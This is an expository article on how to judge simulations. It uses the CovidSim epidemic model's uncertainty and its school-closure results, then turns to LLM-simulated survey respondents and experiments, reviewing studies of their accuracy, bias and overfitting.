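The group in Amsterdam, London and Poznań applied this method to CovidSim, which has 940 parameters. Many of them, such as those for vaccination, played no part in the covid-19 simulations. With advice from the Imperial team, the researchers picked 60 to vary. Testing every combination of just two values for each would take more than a billion billion runs, so they used a method that adds test values only where they matter. It begins with one value per parameter and builds a simple approximation of the model's output. It then tries new values and adds more for the parameters where CovidSim's output differs most from the approximation. Three exploratory rounds left 19 influential parameters. The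 final analysis ran CovidSim 3,000 times for each of two scenarios, both combining school closures, case isolation, household quarantine and general social distancing. The method requires no knowledge of the program's internal workings, so in principle it would also work on a simulated society of language models.

Three parameters accounted for about half of the variance in deaths in one scenario and two-thirds in the other. They were the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious, the delay before people with symptoms isolate, and how far social distancing reduces contacts. The first mattered mainly at the start of the epidemic. The other two concern how people respond to the policy, which is hard to measure before the policy exists. Interactions between parameters accounted for no more than 10 to 20 percent of the variance.

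The researchers also compared the spread of the output with the spread of the inputs. On average, an input's standard deviation was about 20 percent of its mean. For deaths it was 61 percent in the first scenario and 39 percent in the second, about three and two times as large. Exponential growth makes some amplification inevitable. In 30 days, cases that double every three days grow about 1,000-fold, while cases that double every four days grow about 180-fold. The factors also look large because they compare the average spread of a single input with the spread of an output that combines all 19. A formula that multiplied 19 independent inputs with this spread would have a factor of about five. CovidSim's factor of three shows that a single predicted number could be badly misleading, but not that the model is unusually fragile.

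In the first scenario, Report 9 had predicted 8,700 deaths over about two years. The new runs averaged roughly twice that, and a few reached five or six times the original figure. Even this range was clearly below the UK's recorded deaths, which had passed 40,000 by June 2020, according to Pulse's *Lockdown stopped 470k Covid-19 deaths in UK, say researchers*. The second scenario, with a higher R0 and looser triggers for restrictions, came closer to the recorded deaths but did not match them either. In both scenarios, the simulated epidemic grew too slowly at the start.

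The ranges missed because the researchers had varied the 19 parameters but held R0, the start of the epidemic and the triggers fixed within each scenario. A 95 percent range covers only uncertainty in the inputs that researchers vary. The researchers acknowledged this, and added that Report 9 had not claimed to match the death count of the following months.

### Validation: what deaths under lockdown can show

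Rice, Wynne, Ackland and colleagues at Edinburgh (2020) got a much better match in *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019*. CovidSim followed the recorded deaths well when they set R0 between 3 and 3.5 and started the epidemic earlier. They wrote that the model "would have produced a good forecast" with an R0 of about 3.5. But they chose that value after seeing the deaths, so the match is a result of tuning. They also acknowledged that they could have fitted the data by changing other parameters.

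A good match under lockdown still leaves out what people would have done without one. The simplest epidemic theory, in which everyone mixes at random, shows how much this matters. If *R* is the average number of people a case would infect at the start, the share *z* of the population that eventually catches the virus satisfies

1 − *z* = e^(−*Rz*)

The table applies this to a population of 65 million, with a fatality ratio of 0.9 percent and an R0 of 2.4. It assumes that people voluntarily reduce their contacts by the same amount throughout the epidemic.

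| Voluntary cut in contacts | *R* | Share infected | Deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.4 | 88% | 510,000 |
| 25% | 1.8 | 73% | 430,000 |
| 50% | 1.2 | 31% | 180,000 |

The first row matches Report 9 partly by luck, since CovidSim simulated fewer infections. The important difference is between the rows. Deaths recorded under lockdown reflect both government orders and private caution, and they don't show how cautious people would have been without the orders. The true number of deaths could also have been higher than 510,000, because Report 9 did not count the extra deaths that overwhelmed hospitals would have caused.

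A later estimate can be used to reach the same figure as Report 9, but it doesn't confirm that figure, because it also comes from an Imperial model. NIHR Imperial BRC's *Non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* (2020) estimates that lockdown saved about 470,000 lives in the UK up to 4 May. Adding the 40,000 people who had died by early June gives 510,000, exactly the figure in Report 9. However, the estimate covers a different period from Report 9. Nobody counted the lives saved, so both models may be wrong even though the figures match.

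The observed deaths are more useful for checking the assumptions behind the forecast. Antibody surveys in mid-2020 suggested that about 5 percent of the population had been infected, while Rice and colleagues' best fit implied about 10 percent. In a population of 67 million, 40,000 deaths would then mean a fatality ratio of 1.2 or 0.6 percent, on either side of the 0.9 percent that Ferguson and colleagues had assumed. The epidemic also grew at least as fast early on as they had expected. This is decent evidence that an epidemic that infected most of the country would have killed several hundred thousand people. Whether it would have infected most of the country depends on how people would have behaved.

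### Ranking policies instead of counting deaths

A common defence of such models is that they can rank policies correctly even when their death counts are wrong. If the assumed fatality ratio is twice the true one, the model doubles the deaths under every policy and the ranking stays the same. Ferguson and colleagues made this argument, writing that the relative effectiveness of policies was insensitive to R0, to the fatality ratio and to whether the local trigger for the measures was an absolute number of cases or a number per head.

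Their results don't fully support this. The table gives the percentage reductions they predicted from two packages of measures. Both packages started at 100 intensive-care cases and lasted three months, or four for the over-70s.

| | Peak beds, R0 2.4 | Peak beds, R0 2.2 | Deaths, R0 2.4 | Deaths, R0 2.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Isolation, quarantine and distancing for over-70s | 67 | 69 | 49 | 49 |
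| The same with schools and universities closed | 69 | 48 | 29 | 19 |

Closing schools slightly reduces the peak demand for intensive-care beds if R0 is 2.4, but greatly increases it if R0 is 2.2. Closing schools leads to more deaths in both cases.

Rice and colleagues set out to explain the extra deaths. They reran the policies and separated the deaths during the first wave, while restrictions were in force, from the total over 800 days. Their manuscript gives these figures for an R0 of 2.4 and the same trigger, in thousands of deaths across the UK:

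| Policy | First wave | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Isolation and quarantine | 252 | 355 |
| With distancing for everyone | 21 | 440 |
| With distancing for over-70s | 177 | 262 |
| With distancing for over-70s and closed schools | 75 | 357 |

Distancing for everyone is the best of the four policies in the first wave but the worst overall. Rice and colleagues explain that strong measures leave most people without immunity, so a second wave follows when the measures end. With schools closed, fewer young people catch the virus early on. Many catch it after schools reopen and are still spreading it when the over-70s stop distancing. The final death toll depends mainly on the ages of the people infected, and less on their number.

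These results don't show that Britain was wrong to close its schools. As a retired doctor pointed out in The BMJ's *The study conclusions may be misleading*, the simulations end the restrictions after three or four months and never bring them back. They also leave out vaccines, which could save many of the people whose infections the restrictions had postponed. Report 9 had recommended a different strategy, suppression, in which the government would reimpose distancing and school closures whenever intensive-care cases rose to a trigger level, until a vaccine arrived. Under that strategy, closing schools reduced simulated deaths at every trigger and every R0 tested. With an R0 of 2.4 and the lowest trigger, adding school closures to isolation, quarantine and general distancing cut deaths over two years from 85,000 to 8,700.

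So the ranking of school closures could change with R0, the outcome the government cared about, and what it did after the first wave. An error in the fatality ratio doesn't change the ranking because it affects every policy alike, but an error about whether restrictions will return can, because it favours some policies over others. Broader comparisons were less sensitive to the assumptions. Every package in these tables did better than doing nothing, whatever the R0, the trigger or the period counted. Before Report 9, Imperial's modellers had told the government's advisers that there was too little data for high confidence in predictions about individual policies, but that a combination of two or more was likely to have a major effect.

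Ragonnet, Hughes and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the impact of school closures on the COVID-19 dynamics*, returned to the question with a different model. They fitted it to the epidemics of 74 countries from 2020 to 2022, including new variants and vaccination, and then simulated the same years with schools open. Their central estimates were that closures reduced deaths in 65 countries but increased them by 7 percent in the UK, the largest increase of any country. The reason was similar to the one in CovidSim, a shift of infections towards older people. But the uncertainty was large, and the entire 95 percent range indicated fewer deaths in only 20 countries.

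Two quite different models therefore indicate that closing schools may have increased deaths in Britain. The result is thus less likely to be a quirk of CovidSim, but both models rely on assumptions about how people would have behaved in circumstances that never arose. Ragonnet and colleagues changed only the contacts in schools and left the rest of people's behaviour as it had been. For Morocco, this produced more deaths in the first wave alone than the model gave for all three years with closures. Moroccans would very likely have changed their behaviour during such a wave.

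## Survey answers from simulated individuals

The models of school closures depended on guesses about how people would have behaved. Pollsters can ask people instead, but only about 0.5 to 2 percent of Americans answer their calls and texts and complete an interview, according to Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* They wrote the report for Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and would lose business if simulated ones worked well. Other companies now sell answers from simulated people, often called silicon samples.

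These simulations are easier to check than epidemic models because a researcher can usually ask the real person the same question. But when a client relies on a simulation for a question that nobody has asked real people, there are no real answers to compare it with.

### From a profile to an answer

Verasight published the text it gives to the LLM for one simulated person. It describes a Black man aged 45 to 64 in South Carolina, with a high school education or less and a household income under $25,000. He calls himself an independent and very liberal, did not vote in 2024, and gets his news from television. Demographic details such as his age and income come from a real census record, while the political ones are a statistical model's estimates.

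The program presents these facts to the LLM as the record of an interview and tells it to answer 16 questions as this participant. The LLM must first reason about how the man's party, ideology and background would shape his views, then give a probability for each possible answer. Verasight does this for 1,000 simulated people, weights them to match the population, and adds up the probabilities to get the poll results.

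Other researchers ask the LLM for a single answer instead of probabilities, or give it much more information. A digital twin simulates one particular person, using that person's interview or earlier survey answers. Researchers can also fine-tune the LLM, which means training it further on people's real answers.

### Eighty-five percent of what?

The best-known test of this kind is in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, by Park, Zou and colleagues (2024). They recruited 1,052 Americans chosen to resemble the country's adult population. An AI interviewer spoke with each of them for about two hours, using a script that sociologists had written for another project, on topics ranging from their childhood to their views on policing. The participants then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and answered them again two weeks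 later. The researchers gave an LLM each person's whole transcript, about 6,500 words on average, and had it answer the same questions as that person would.

The LLM chose the same answer as the participant 68.85 percent of the time. Participants repeated their own earlier answers only 81.25 percent of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 0.85, so the study became known for simulating people 85 percent as accurately as they reproduce their own answers.

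Some adjustment of this kind is reasonable, since nobody should expect a simulation to predict which answers a person will change on a whim. But the ratio doesn't show how well a program could do without knowing anything about the person. In a 2026 version of the paper, which uses a newer LLM, Park and colleagues report that guessing the most common answer to each question would be right 59.3 percent of the time. The last two columns below follow from their raw figures.

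| Method | Same answer as the person (%) | Divided by the repeat rate (%) | Share of the possible improvement (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3 | 75 | 0 |
| LLM with interview | 69.4 | 87 | 50 |
| LLM with interview and survey answers | 72.8 | 92 | 67 |
| LLM fine-tuned on participants' answers | 75.2 | 95 | 79 |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5 | 100 | 100 |

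A program that gives everyone the same answer scores 75 percent. With the interview, the LLM scores 87 percent, which is half of the way from that baseline to the participants' own consistency. That is still an achievement, and the newer results are clearly better. In the 2024 version, simulations that used only age, gender, race and political ideology scored 71 percent after the division, so they may well have done worse than the baseline.

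The ratio also treats all mistakes alike, although some cancel out in a poll and others add up. Suppose 50 of 100 people say yes to a question and 50 say no. Two weeks later, ten people have switched in each direction, so 80 have repeated their answer and the result is still 50 to 50. A simulation that gets all the yes answers right but turns 20 of the no answers into yes also matches 80 people. Dividing 80 by 80 gives it a score of 100 percent, even though it predicts a result of 70 to 30.

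The 2026 version measures several such distortions. With demographic information alone, the standard deviation of the simulated answers to a typical question was only 70 percent of that of the real answers. Adding the interviews and survey answers raised this to 87 percent. The simulated people were also too consistent ideologically. The average correlation between their attitudes and their place on the left-right scale was 0.57 with demographics and 0.38 with the full information, compared with 0.26 among the real participants. Park and colleagues say that simulating individuals accurately does not guarantee an accurate picture of the population.

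Richer information did not improve predictions in five economic games played for real money. The simulations' average errors were between 0.27 and 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, while predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. The participants' own choices differed by 0.21 between the two sessions. An interview apparently reveals much more about what people will say in a survey than about how they will divide money.

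### Digital twins on new questions

The General Social Survey is well known, so an LLM may have learned much about its results in training. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested twins largely on new material. The twins were based on an existing dataset of people who had each answered more than 500 questions on topics including personality, finances and reasoning. An earlier test of twins built from these answers had reported that they were 88 percent as accurate at predicting people's answers as people were at repeating them.

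The researchers invited the same people to take part in 19 further studies, on topics from hiring algorithms to luxury goods, and 1,784 of them did. For each of 164 outcomes, which the researchers had registered in advance, they compared every person's answer with that of the person's twin. Their accuracy measure is

accuracy = 1 − average distance between the two answers / range of the scale

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83.

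| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random answers, no LLM | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The hundreds of extra answers improved accuracy by 0.002, which is not statistically significant. They improved the correlation more, which measures whether people who give higher answers have twins that also give higher answers. Peng and colleagues explain the difference with two people who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. Twins based on demographics might both answer 3, while twins based on everything might answer 3 and 5. Each twin is one point off in both cases, but only the second pair gets the order right. A company choosing which customers to send an offer might need only the order. But a correlation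 of 0.20 is weak, about the same as between height and intelligence.

Park and colleagues reported much higher correlations in 2024, including 0.78 for personality. But they calculated each correlation across the different measures for one person, whereas Peng and colleagues calculated it across people for one question. A high correlation is easier to get the first way. Nearly everybody agrees that they like fair treatment and disagrees that they enjoy being cheated, so a program that always gives an average person's answers will match the pattern in almost any individual, even though it can't tell one individual from another.

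The twins' answers varied less than the people's for 154 of the 164 outcomes. Their averages were off by about 0.35 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues compare to the error from surveying about ten people. The twins' answers showed more trust in other people and more acceptance of hiring algorithms than their human counterparts' answers did, and they tended to be correct on factual questions that the humans got wrong. The twins were most accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics.

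These results come mainly from GPT-4.1, an older LLM. The researchers also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but no version had a correlation above 0.232. In *AI agents aren’t ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, a September 2026 Science News article about the research, Gupta (2026) drew the same conclusion about simulating individuals.

Park and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results. They compared each simulation with the real person and with a generic simulation that had no personal information. Simulations based on demographics agreed with the generic one 75 percent of the time and with the person 61 percent, much as Peng and colleagues would expect. Simulations based on interviews and survey answers agreed with the generic one 64 percent of the time and with the person 73 percent. A better LLM, richer interviews and more familiar questions could each explain the better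 results. The two studies differ in all three, so we cannot tell from comparing them which matters most.

### Good totals from bad groups

Many clients need answers only for a population and its main groups, not for individuals. In *Silicon Samples and Synthetic Surveys*, Smith (2026) and five colleagues at the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, tested whether digital twins built from profile information could reproduce the results of high-quality opinion polls. They concluded in their report of 30 September that the twins estimate public opinion poorly and make especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. According to *AI survey samples poorly replicate human public opinion* (2026), a chapter of the report, the twins also tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal.

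Both faults can arise when a simulation gives each person the answer that is most likely for someone of that kind. Suppose that a policy has the support of 70 percent of one group and 40 percent of another, and that the groups are equally large:

| | Real support | Support if everyone gives their group's most likely answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First group | 70% | 100% |
| Second group | 40% | 0% |
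| Everyone | 55% | 50% |

The simulated total is only five points off, but the simulated difference between the groups is 100 points instead of 30. A client who checked only the total, or only which side had the majority in each group, would be fairly satisfied.

Researchers at Prolific, which recruits human participants for studies and so competes with simulated ones, found this pattern in a survey of 996 Americans. Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study* reports that simulating each participant from demographics roughly tripled the error in the distribution of answers, compared with asking the LLM once for the overall percentages. Adding interview transcripts reduced the error, but asking once for the overall percentages was still more accurate. Asking for probabilities instead of one answer per person cut the error by 35 to 48 percent.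 The method that reproduced the distribution least accurately was among the best at identifying the most popular answer.

Using probabilities can instead understate differences between groups. When Verasight used them, its simulated Democrats and Republicans were too similar because the LLM pulled both parties towards an even split. The average error was 13.8 points for Democrats and 11.7 for Republicans, but only 6.6 for the population as a whole, where the errors partly cancelled. Because the direction of the bias depends on the method, a client can't correct for it without knowing how the particular simulation behaves.

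### Familiar questions and new ones

Verasight's results also varied greatly by question. For each question, Morris and colleagues compared the simulated percentages with those from real surveys and averaged the errors over the possible answers. The questions below had some of the smallest and largest average errors.

| Question | Average error (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| Which party's candidate would you vote for in the election for Congress? | 1.8 |
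| Do you approve of President Trump's performance? | 2.1 |
| Should Washington, DC become a state? | 8.8 |
| How likely are you to consider a new party's candidate? | 10.1 |
| How should Congress balance taxes, spending and the deficit? | 11.0 |
| How much have you heard about the US strike in Venezuela? | 12.8 |

Pollsters ask the first two questions constantly, and the simulation did about as well on them as a second real poll of 1,000 people would have. The strike in Venezuela happened after the LLM was trained, so its training data contained nothing about the public's reaction. In an earlier Verasight test, the average error was 14.5 points across 52 questions on politics and other subjects, such as health and technology. The simulation was most accurate on questions that clients could have answered without it, by looking up a recent poll.

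Overfitting to observables is a serious danger here. A seller that demonstrates its product on presidential approval can truthfully advertise an error of 2 points, and might reduce that error without improving the simulation on new questions. But the LLM could have done well on the first two questions without memorising poll results. Morris and colleagues say that party, ideology and past vote explain over 95 percent of the variation in the answers to both, and the simulation already had estimates of all three. The test can't separate the effects of familiarity and party loyalty.

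Verasight's commercial interest is a reason for caution, although some details of the test favoured the simulation. The team told the LLM in the prompt roughly how often people say "don't know" to different kinds of question. The team also reports how changes to its method affected the error, which fell from about 8.0 to 6.7 points when the LLM reasoned step by step. If the team chose its final method partly on these results, the 16 questions were no longer a held-out test, and the error on new questions might be higher. But more than half of the overall error may come from the statistical model used to predict each person's politics, which a simulation of real individuals would not need.

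The elections of November 2026 were a stricter test because no training data could contain the results. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared synthetic polls with averages of real ones in 14 Senate races. The typical error in the margin between the two parties was 8.3 points for the synthetic polls and 6.4 for the real ones. The synthetic polls still had some value, but 14 races are too few for a precise comparison.

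Some recent results on new questions are much better than Verasight's. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) measures error by total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to move to another option for the simulated and real distributions to match. Two recent LLMs given a few examples had errors of 3.7 and 3.3 percent on new questions. By the same measure, Verasight's average error of 6.6 points per option would be about 13 percent on a question with four options.

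This large gap suggests that simulations don't have to perform poorly on new questions. But small errors may be easier to achieve when groups give similar answers. On another set of questions in the European study, its own system had an error of 4.5 percent, about a fifth lower than the 5.6 percent error from assigning the national percentages to every group.

### Repeating the same wrong answer

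Clients may also be reassured when a simulation gives the same results twice. Steffen Jahn and three colleagues tested whether they should be by running the same survey on attitudes to plant-based meat in three weekly waves, with human participants and with simulated ones from ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), a post on a German research centre's blog, summarised the study in November.

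When the researchers asked an LLM to produce a whole batch of respondents at once, the results passed 59 percent of the checks for consistency between survey waves. When they first had it create a varied set of characters and then expand them into a larger sample, the results passed 86 percent, almost the same as the 87 percent for real people. But agreement with the real people stayed below 50 percent for nearly all the simulated samples, including the most consistent ones. Consistency checks therefore can't establish that simulated answers are accurate, and rerunning CovidSim couldn't establish the accuracy of its results either.

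Researchers usually compare their simulations with people, but often only on averages. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies, most of which were widely cited or came from leading AI conferences. Fourteen included some comparison with real human data or published findings. All 14 checked averages, but only nine checked how much the answers varied, and seven of those nine found too little variation. Wu and colleagues attribute the low variation to training, which rewards an LLM for predicting common expressions and so favours typical answers over unusual ones.

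A correct average can be useless for some decisions. Suppose half of a shop's customers would pay up to 5 euros for a product and the other half would pay up to 15. A simulation in which everybody would pay up to 10 has the right average. If the shop sets the price at 12 euros, the simulation predicts no sales, but half the customers would buy.

### How many people a simulation is worth

Adding simulated people to a poll costs almost nothing and reduces random error, as adding real people does, but it doesn't reduce the bias they all share from the LLM. When Verasight went from 500 simulated people to 5,000, its average error fell only from 6.8 to 6.7 points.

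Ordinary statistical formulas ignore that bias. For a question with two answers, the usual 95 percent confidence interval is

share saying yes ± 1.96 × √(share × (1 − share) / *k*)

where *k* is the number of respondents. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-Based Survey Simulations*, developed a way to choose *k* so that the interval allows for the bias as well. They extended the work in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, revised in June 2026, which uses an example where 40 percent of real people would say yes but the LLM tends towards 60 percent. If the simulated share is exactly 60 percent, the usual formula gives these intervals:

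| Simulated respondents | 95 percent interval | Contains the true 40 percent? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 30% to 90% | yes |
| 20 | 39% to 81% | yes |
| 100 | 50% to 70% | no |
| 1,000 | 57% to 63% | no |

With 1,000 simulated people, the surveyor would report a margin of error of 3 points for an estimate that is wrong by 20. With 10, the interval is wide enough to allow for that error but too wide to be much use. The best number of simulated people lies in between and depends on the size of the bias, which the surveyor doesn't know for a new question.

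Huang and colleagues estimate it from old questions that real people have already answered:

1. Collect questions similar to the new one, with the real results.
2. Simulate many answers to each question.
3. For each possible *k*, calculate an interval for every question from its first *k* simulated answers.
4. Count how often the interval misses the real result.
5. Choose the largest *k* for which the share of misses is low enough, both at that *k* and at every smaller one.

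For a 95 percent interval, "low enough" means 2.5 percent, half of the 5 percent miss rate that such an interval allows. The stricter limit is necessary because the real results are also estimates from samples. When an interval misses the true percentage, the sample result lies on the far side of the truth only about half of the time. The other half of the time, it lies closer to the interval and may fall inside, which hides the miss. With 200 old questions, the rule allows up to five observed misses. The method also widens all the intervals by a fixed factor, because otherwise even the best *k* might not give enough coverage.

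Huang and colleagues interpret the chosen *k* by comparing the LLM to a call centre with a hidden staff of real people, drawn at random from the population. One staff member answers each query, so a client could call thousands of times and still learn only the staff's opinions. Under certain assumptions, *k* is roughly the size of this staff, and so the number of real respondents the LLM is worth. Peng and colleagues' comparison with a sample of ten people is a cruder version of a similar idea.

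The method works with any LLM, because a worse one gets a smaller *k* and wider intervals. But its guarantee is an average over many questions, so the interval for any particular question may still miss the true answer. The guarantee is also weaker when there are few old questions. For questions with two answers, the guaranteed coverage falls short of the target by roughly √(2/*m*), where *m* is the number of old questions. With 200 old questions, the guaranteed coverage of a nominal 95 percent interval is only about 85 percent, although actual coverage may be higher.

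The guarantee also assumes that the new question comes at random from the same pool as the old ones. Verasight's errors show what could happen if it doesn't. If the old questions were all like presidential approval, with a bias of 2 points and opinion split about evenly, a surveyor could use about 2,400 simulated respondents before the usual interval began to miss the truth. For a question with a bias of 13 points, the limit would be fewer than 60. A surveyor who chose *k* from the first kind of question and used it on the second would report a margin of error of 2 points when the real error was 13. To prevent this, the surveyor must judge whether the new question resembles the old ones before knowing its answer, just as the weapons laboratories must judge whether a new warhead is close enough to those already tested.

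## Experiments run on simulated participants

While a poll measures what people think now, an experiment estimates what would change if somebody did something differently, such as sending voters a leaflet. Researchers randomly assign some participants to a treatment group, which reads the leaflet, and the rest to a control group, which doesn't. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so the difference between their average answers estimates the leaflet's treatment effect. To simulate the experiment, a researcher gives an LLM a description of each participant, adds the text of the leaflet for those in the treatment group, and compares the two groups' answers.

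A simulation can get the answers wrong and the effect right, or the other way round. In this invented example, the numbers are average support for a policy on a scale from 0 to 100:

| | Control | Treatment | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real people | 50 | 53 | +3 |
| Simulation A | 60 | 63 | +3 |
| Simulation B | 51 | 50 | −1 |

Simulation A misses both averages by 10 points, but the errors cancel when one average is subtracted from the other. Simulation B comes within 3 points of both averages, yet a campaign that trusted it would drop a leaflet that works. The estimated effect is right only if the model discrepancy is the same in both groups. Researchers can't check this with ordinary survey data, because the respondents never saw the leaflet.

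### GPT-4 and 70 American experiments

*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) made simulated experiments famous. It covered 70 survey experiments on nationally representative American samples, with 476 treatment effects and 105,165 participants. GPT-4, an LLM released in 2023, simulated how such samples would respond to the materials in each experiment. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, which equalled or beat the accuracy of human forecasters.

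An LLM could achieve this from memory if its training data included the published results. The *Nature* version, *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), has slightly different totals, 469 effects and 119,330 participants. It reports that the correlation stayed high for studies that had not been published or posted by GPT-4's training cutoff. GPT-4 can't have memorised those results, though it may have read about many similar experiments. Few researchers run this check. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 53 studies comparing LLMs with human participants, of which only the one by Hewitt and colleagues had tested predictions on new scenarios.

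The predicted effects were systematically too large, by a factor of about two according to Steve Bickley of Queensland University of Technology. Correlation doesn't measure this error. Suppose three messages actually raise support for a charity by 1, 2 and 4 points, and an LLM predicts 2, 4 and 8. The correlation is perfect, and a charity that wants only the best message will choose correctly. But if a message has to gain 3 points to pay for itself, the charity will also pay for the second one, which is predicted to gain 4 points but gains only 2.

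Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested their method on 15 megastudies, large experiments that test many treatments at once, with 606 effects in all. The correlations were lower but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. Ranking a dozen attempts to change the same behaviour is presumably harder than telling a strong experiment on one subject from a weak one on another.

Counting how often a simulation finds the same significant effects as a real study can be even more misleading. Hullman and colleagues describe an attempt to repeat 156 psychology and management studies with LLMs. The LLMs reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81 percent of the main effects, but they also produced significant effects in up to 83 percent of the cases where human participants had shown none. The figures vary by LLM, but if a single LLM had both rates, a significant simulated result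 would be almost no evidence that the effect was real.

### Climate messages in 62 countries

When the real effect is unknown, a user has to assume that a simulation with more realistic answers also gives more accurate effects. None of the evidence above shows whether this is true. Li and Ji (2026) tested it in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* by measuring realism and accuracy in the same simulated people.

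Li and Ji used an existing experiment in which researchers had randomly assigned 59,508 people in 62 countries to one of 11 climate interventions or to none. For example, some participants learned how many scientists agree about climate change, while others wrote a letter to a future generation. The researchers then measured belief in climate change and support for climate policies, both from 0 to 100. They also measured action by giving participants a task that could get up to eight trees planted. Li and Ji converted the number of trees to the same 100-point scale.

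Li and Ji simulated every participant with three small LLMs: GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. One profile describes a 39-year-old American man with a college education who puts himself at 87 on a scale from liberal to conservative. He owns a washing machine and a freezer, and thinks that 51 percent of climate scientists have concluded that humans are changing the climate. If the real man had received an intervention, the prompt also included its text.

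For comparison, Li and Ji fitted two kinds of regression, a standard statistical formula, to the same facts about 80 percent of the participants and tested them on the rest. The errors are in points on the 100-point scales:

| | Error in a person's answers | Error in a treatment effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three LLMs | 24.3 to 26.1 | 8.7 to 9.4 |
| Two regressions | 23.0 to 23.7 | 4.3 to 4.4 |

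On individual answers the LLMs were only 7 percent worse than the regressions, but their errors on effects were about twice as large.

The regressions had the advantage of training on data from real people who had received each intervention. Nobody has such data for an untested message, so regression couldn't replace an LLM there. Random noise also inflates the errors in the last column. With 62 countries and 12 groups, each group had only about 80 people per country. If their answers had a standard deviation of 30 points, even a perfect forecast of the true effect would differ from the measured one by almost 4 points on average. The regressions may therefore have been close to the best possible score. Noise doesn't explain why the LLMs did so much worse, since both methods were scored against the same measured effects.

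Realism also poorly predicted where the effects would be accurate. Across countries, the correlation between the error in GPT's answers and the error in its effects was 0.10, although noise may have weakened it. Of the ten countries where GPT's answers were most realistic, only Chile, China and Portugal were also among the ten where its effects were most accurate, compared with the one or two countries expected by chance.

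### Better answers and worse effects

Li and Ji then refined their prompts without looking at any treatment effects, as a practitioner would have to. They tested several prompts on 5,093 people from the control group, compared the prompts by their error in predicting individual answers, and chose two to use on the whole experiment. The first adds the real answers of six similar people from the same country. The second is based on a psychological theory of environmental behaviour and has the LLM infer the person's values, beliefs and sense of obligation before it predicts an answer.

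The prompt with examples gave the most realistic answers in all three LLMs, with errors between 22.8 and 25.0 points, but it increased the error in treatment effects in eight of the nine combinations of LLM and outcome. For tree planting, that error rose from 16.4 to 36.7 points with Gemini and from 8.4 to 44.2 with Claude. Treatment effects got less accurate even though the examples for a simulated person in a treatment group came from real people who had received the same intervention, which is more help than anyone would have in practice.

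The theory-based prompt reduced the error in effects in eight of the nine combinations, to between 5.4 and 5.8 points overall. But it made answers more realistic in some combinations and less realistic in others, so a practitioner choosing by realism would have picked the prompt with examples. Prompts that improved realism more tended to make the effects less accurate (correlation −0.52, with a wide 95 percent range from −0.79 to −0.07).

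This is overfitting to observables, and it took very little tuning. The choice of prompt accounted for less than 1 percent of the variation in the realism errors, so it would have looked unimportant to somebody checking only those errors. But the prompt, on its own and in combination with the type of outcome, accounted for 21 to 65 percent of the variation in the errors on effects.

Tree planting had the largest errors, probably because the LLMs predicted people's actions from their beliefs. Among the real participants, the correlation between belief in climate change and trees planted was only 0.11. In GPT's simulations, the correlation was 0.39 with the original prompt, 0.49 with examples and 0.75 with the theory.

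Li and Ji also rewrote three of the interventions to see what GPT was responding to. When they reversed the argument about scientific consensus so that it opposed climate action, GPT's overestimate of its effect on belief fell by 4.5 points, as would be expected if GPT was responding to the argument. Its errors on tree planting didn't follow this pattern. They rose by 3.5 points when Li and Ji removed the persuasive parts and fell by 1.3 points when they reversed the argument. Telling GPT that behaviour changes less than attitudes didn't reliably reduce the tree-planting errors either. The error fell by about 2 points for the consensus message but rose by 8 points for an exercise in which people wrote as their future selves.

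The theory-based prompt gave the most accurate effect estimates but the least realistic link between belief and action, so its accuracy did not come from representing that link better. It may have made the LLMs predict smaller effects, which would help if their main fault was exaggeration.

Two further experiments, with 20,785 people in 12 and 27 countries, also showed no consistent relationship between realism and accuracy. All three experiments concern climate change, and the LLMs were small and are no longer current. A newer LLM might estimate the effects much better, but its user would still need evidence of that, and realistic answers in the control group would be weak evidence.

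### When the treatment changes the participant

Random assignment works because a treatment can't change what people were like before they received it, but in a simulation it can. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of testing two AI health coaches on a simulated 30-year-old man. One coach discusses exercise in technical terms and the other in general terms. The prompt doesn't mention how fit the man is, so the LLM infers this from the conversation. It may play a serious athlete with the technical coach and someone less active with the other. The researcher would then be comparing the coaches on two different men while believing they were the same man.

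Suppose athletes rate any coach 8 out of 10 and everybody else rates any coach 6, so the coach's style makes no difference. If the LLM plays an athlete in 70 percent of the technical conversations and 30 percent of the general ones, the average ratings will be 7.4 and 6.6. The simulated experiment then shows an effect of 0.8 points where there is none.

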